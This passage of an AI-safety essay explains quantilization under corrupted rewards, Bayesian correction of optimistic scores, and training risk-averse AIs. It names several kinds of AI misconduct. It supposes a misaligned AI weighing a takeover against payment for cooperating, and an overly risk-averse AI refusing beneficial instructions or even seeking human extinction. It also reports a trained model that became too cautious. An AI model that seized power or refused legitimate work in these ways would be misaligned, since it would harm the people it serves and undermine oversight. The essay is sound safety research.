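If one state in 1,000 is false, the regret is at most about 0.06. The bound rises to 0.19 if one in 100 is false and to 0.53 if one in ten is false. The Bayesian agent's regret can be close to 1 under the same conditions.

This is still a worst-case argument. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that randomizing would not help if the environment placed the false rewards at random. Their theorem is close to a special case of the cost bound, in which the base distribution over states is uniform and each false state has a hidden cost of at most 1. With one false state in 1,000, k is 0.001, and the earlier formula for the uniform case guarantees 0.955. The theorem guarantees 0.938, because it treats every good state as worth only the threshold.

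The designer has to limit the number of false states and know that good ones are plentiful, but she doesn't need to trust human behaviour. The experiments show how much the second condition matters. The grid has 25 tiles, one of them false, and the table gives the average true reward after a million steps. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and the softmax version takes other actions more often.

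| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

For one false tile in 25, the theorem's recommended threshold is δ = 0.8, with regret bounded at 0.36. With one goal tile, regret was about 0.85. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound requires high rewards to be common and 23 of the 25 tiles were worth only 0.1. With four goal tiles, the same threshold gave the best result in the table. Results also varied greatly between runs, because an agent that draws the false tile stays on it.

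The softmax agent's low scores show that adding noise to actions isn't enough. If many actions lead to the same false state, an agent that randomizes over actions instead of states will usually end up in that state.

Where possible, Everitt and colleagues would rather have the agent cross-check rewards than optimize mildly. If the agent can learn about a state's reward from more than 2m different states, and at most m of them give false information, a majority vote reveals the true reward. The agent can then maximize that reward without needing to be mild.

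### Setting q from the reliability of the proxy

Jeremy Gillen's forum post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* starts from the objection that designers know neither the hidden cost nor how much of it is too much. It proposes testing the proxy to determine how strongly to select. The agent learns a probability distribution over utility functions, for example from labelled demonstrations of a task done well and badly. Held-out demonstrations then show how well this distribution predicts true utility for ordinary policies.

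Gillen scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true utility, so a confident mistake gets a high score. He adds a constant so the score is never negative. The proof of the cost bound then applies, and selecting the top fraction q can raise the average score by a factor of at most 1/q. The agent considers every utility function that satisfies this looser limit and chooses the policy whose worst expected utility is highest, and better test results allow stronger selection.

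So Gillen's rule is also a maxmin rule, but over utility functions instead of costs. It often recommends a quantilizer. If the learned distribution is normal, with the same spread for every action, the score amounts to a squared error. In the uniform case with a root mean square error of 0.018, the best policy is then a quantilizer with q of about 0.07. But if the agent is less certain about the highest-scoring actions, an adversary can put larger errors there, and the best policy may leave those actions out, as it does in one of Gillen's toy examples. Against Taylor's adversary, however, leaving them out only lowers the guarantee.

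To use this method, the designer needs the true utility of a sample of ordinary policies and an agent that can identify which of its estimates are unreliable. Gillen argues that the second requirement is fairly easy to meet, because an agent can learn to be more uncertain about situations further from its training data. Getting the true utilities is harder, because if the people who label the demonstrations overlook a harm, the test will wrongly show that the proxy is reliable.

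Since almost any restraint is optimal for some worst-case problem, a commenter on the post suggests asking which problem designers want to solve. Gillen agrees, and replies that designers can measure the limit in his version instead of guessing it. Another commenter worries that developers will always be tempted to allow slightly more optimization. Gillen thinks they may be less tempted to change a q that follows from a test than one chosen by hand.

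### Correcting the scores instead

A Bayesian who expects the highest score to be too high can lower it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, propose treating each estimate as evidence about an option's value and combining it with a prior. *SAGE* (2026), which applies the idea to the choice of prompts for language models, gives the usual formula. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and an option's score y has a normal error with standard deviation s. The corrected score is

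μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

When we estimate a plan's true value, we should shrink its score toward the mean, slightly if the score is precise and most of the way if it is noisy. Suppose true values in the factory have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Plan 8 is a small change to current practice, so its error has a standard deviation of 1. Plan 10 is untried, so its error has a standard deviation of 4.

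| Plan | Score | b | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 6.0 |

The Bayesian prefers plan 8 to plan 10 and has no reason to randomize between them. If both errors had a standard deviation of 2, the correction would lower the scores of plans 8 and 10 to 6.5 and 7.5, and she would still run plan 10 every time. Her approach is therefore to maximize a better score, which only sometimes means avoiding extreme actions.

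The correction requires much more knowledge than a limit on average cost does. The designer has to estimate how large the error is likely to be for each action, including actions that nobody has tried. If she thought plan 10's error had a standard deviation of 1, its corrected score would be 9. She also needs to know how the errors are distributed. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, an extremely high score is better evidence of a large error than of a good action, so the corrected score can fall as the original score rises.

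Statisticians face a milder form of this problem when they correct for the winner's curse, another name for the same effect, in online experiments. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. They add a separate correction factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction also depends on whether the decision-maker wants accurate estimates or low regret. These researchers can base a prior on many similar experiments, but a designer has nothing comparable for the hidden costs of superhuman plans.

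### Risk-averse AIs

The arguments so far concern errors in the score. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill instead start from an AI that has the wrong goals and might try to seize power. They propose training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Earlier work on the idea includes a conference abstract by Shulman, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*.

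Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion, with a utility function over wealth w in dollars such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

An AI with this utility values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would have nothing if it failed, and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, because it values the universe hardly more than a few hundred dollars. That is about ten cents a day for roughly a decade. With the same probabilities, an AI that values resources linearly would want about 98% of the universe.

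This recommendation differs from quantilization. Replying to a reader's question about quantilizers, Forethought calls them similar in spirit but notes that diminishing marginal utility is compatible with maximizing expected utility. Forethought adds that training a quantilizer is an open problem. It is easy to build a rough one by sampling from a language model, but that doesn't produce an agent that is itself disposed to quantilize when it makes long plans.

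Thornley and MacAskill's agent doesn't need an ambiguity set, but its choices still have a worst-case interpretation. It values the even chance of $100 at $38, just as the agent facing a KL-penalized adversary valued an answer with even chances of a reward of 0 or 1 at 0.38. The two values match because the formulas are the same, so an observer who sees only the agent's choices couldn't tell whether it dislikes risk or distrusts the odds.

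Risk aversion in resources does little about hidden costs. If the factory's AI is certain of every plan's score, a curved utility function still ranks plan 10 first. Risk aversion makes the agent cautious only about risks it perceives, while the cost bound is meant for harms the agent doesn't notice. But the designer doesn't need a safe base distribution or an estimate of k. She needs an AI that thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, and training at low stakes must instil a risk aversion that persists when the stakes are enormous.

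The first condition fails for an AI that is nearly certain to win. Too much risk aversion is also dangerous. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that an AI with a much more sharply curved utility function would rather steal $10 with 99% probability than earn $394 with 51% probability. An overly risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because following it would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future, and might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent worse fates. An agent that gives so much weight to the worst outcomes has some of the faults of the maxmin rule, even though it maximizes expected utility.

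Early attempts to train models to be risk-averse have had mixed results. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to behave as though a description of a risk-averse character were always in their prompt. They then tested the models on questions in new formats, such as with words in place of numerical probabilities. The two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, this simpler training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate reward. Dhoot and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over only partly to astronomically high ones.

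Without such training, current models are only slightly averse to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value they would give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol would give up nothing at the lowest stakes and about 8% at $10 million. An agent with Thornley and MacAskill's example utility function would give up almost all of the expected value at that scale, since it would value an even chance of $20 million or nothing at $69.
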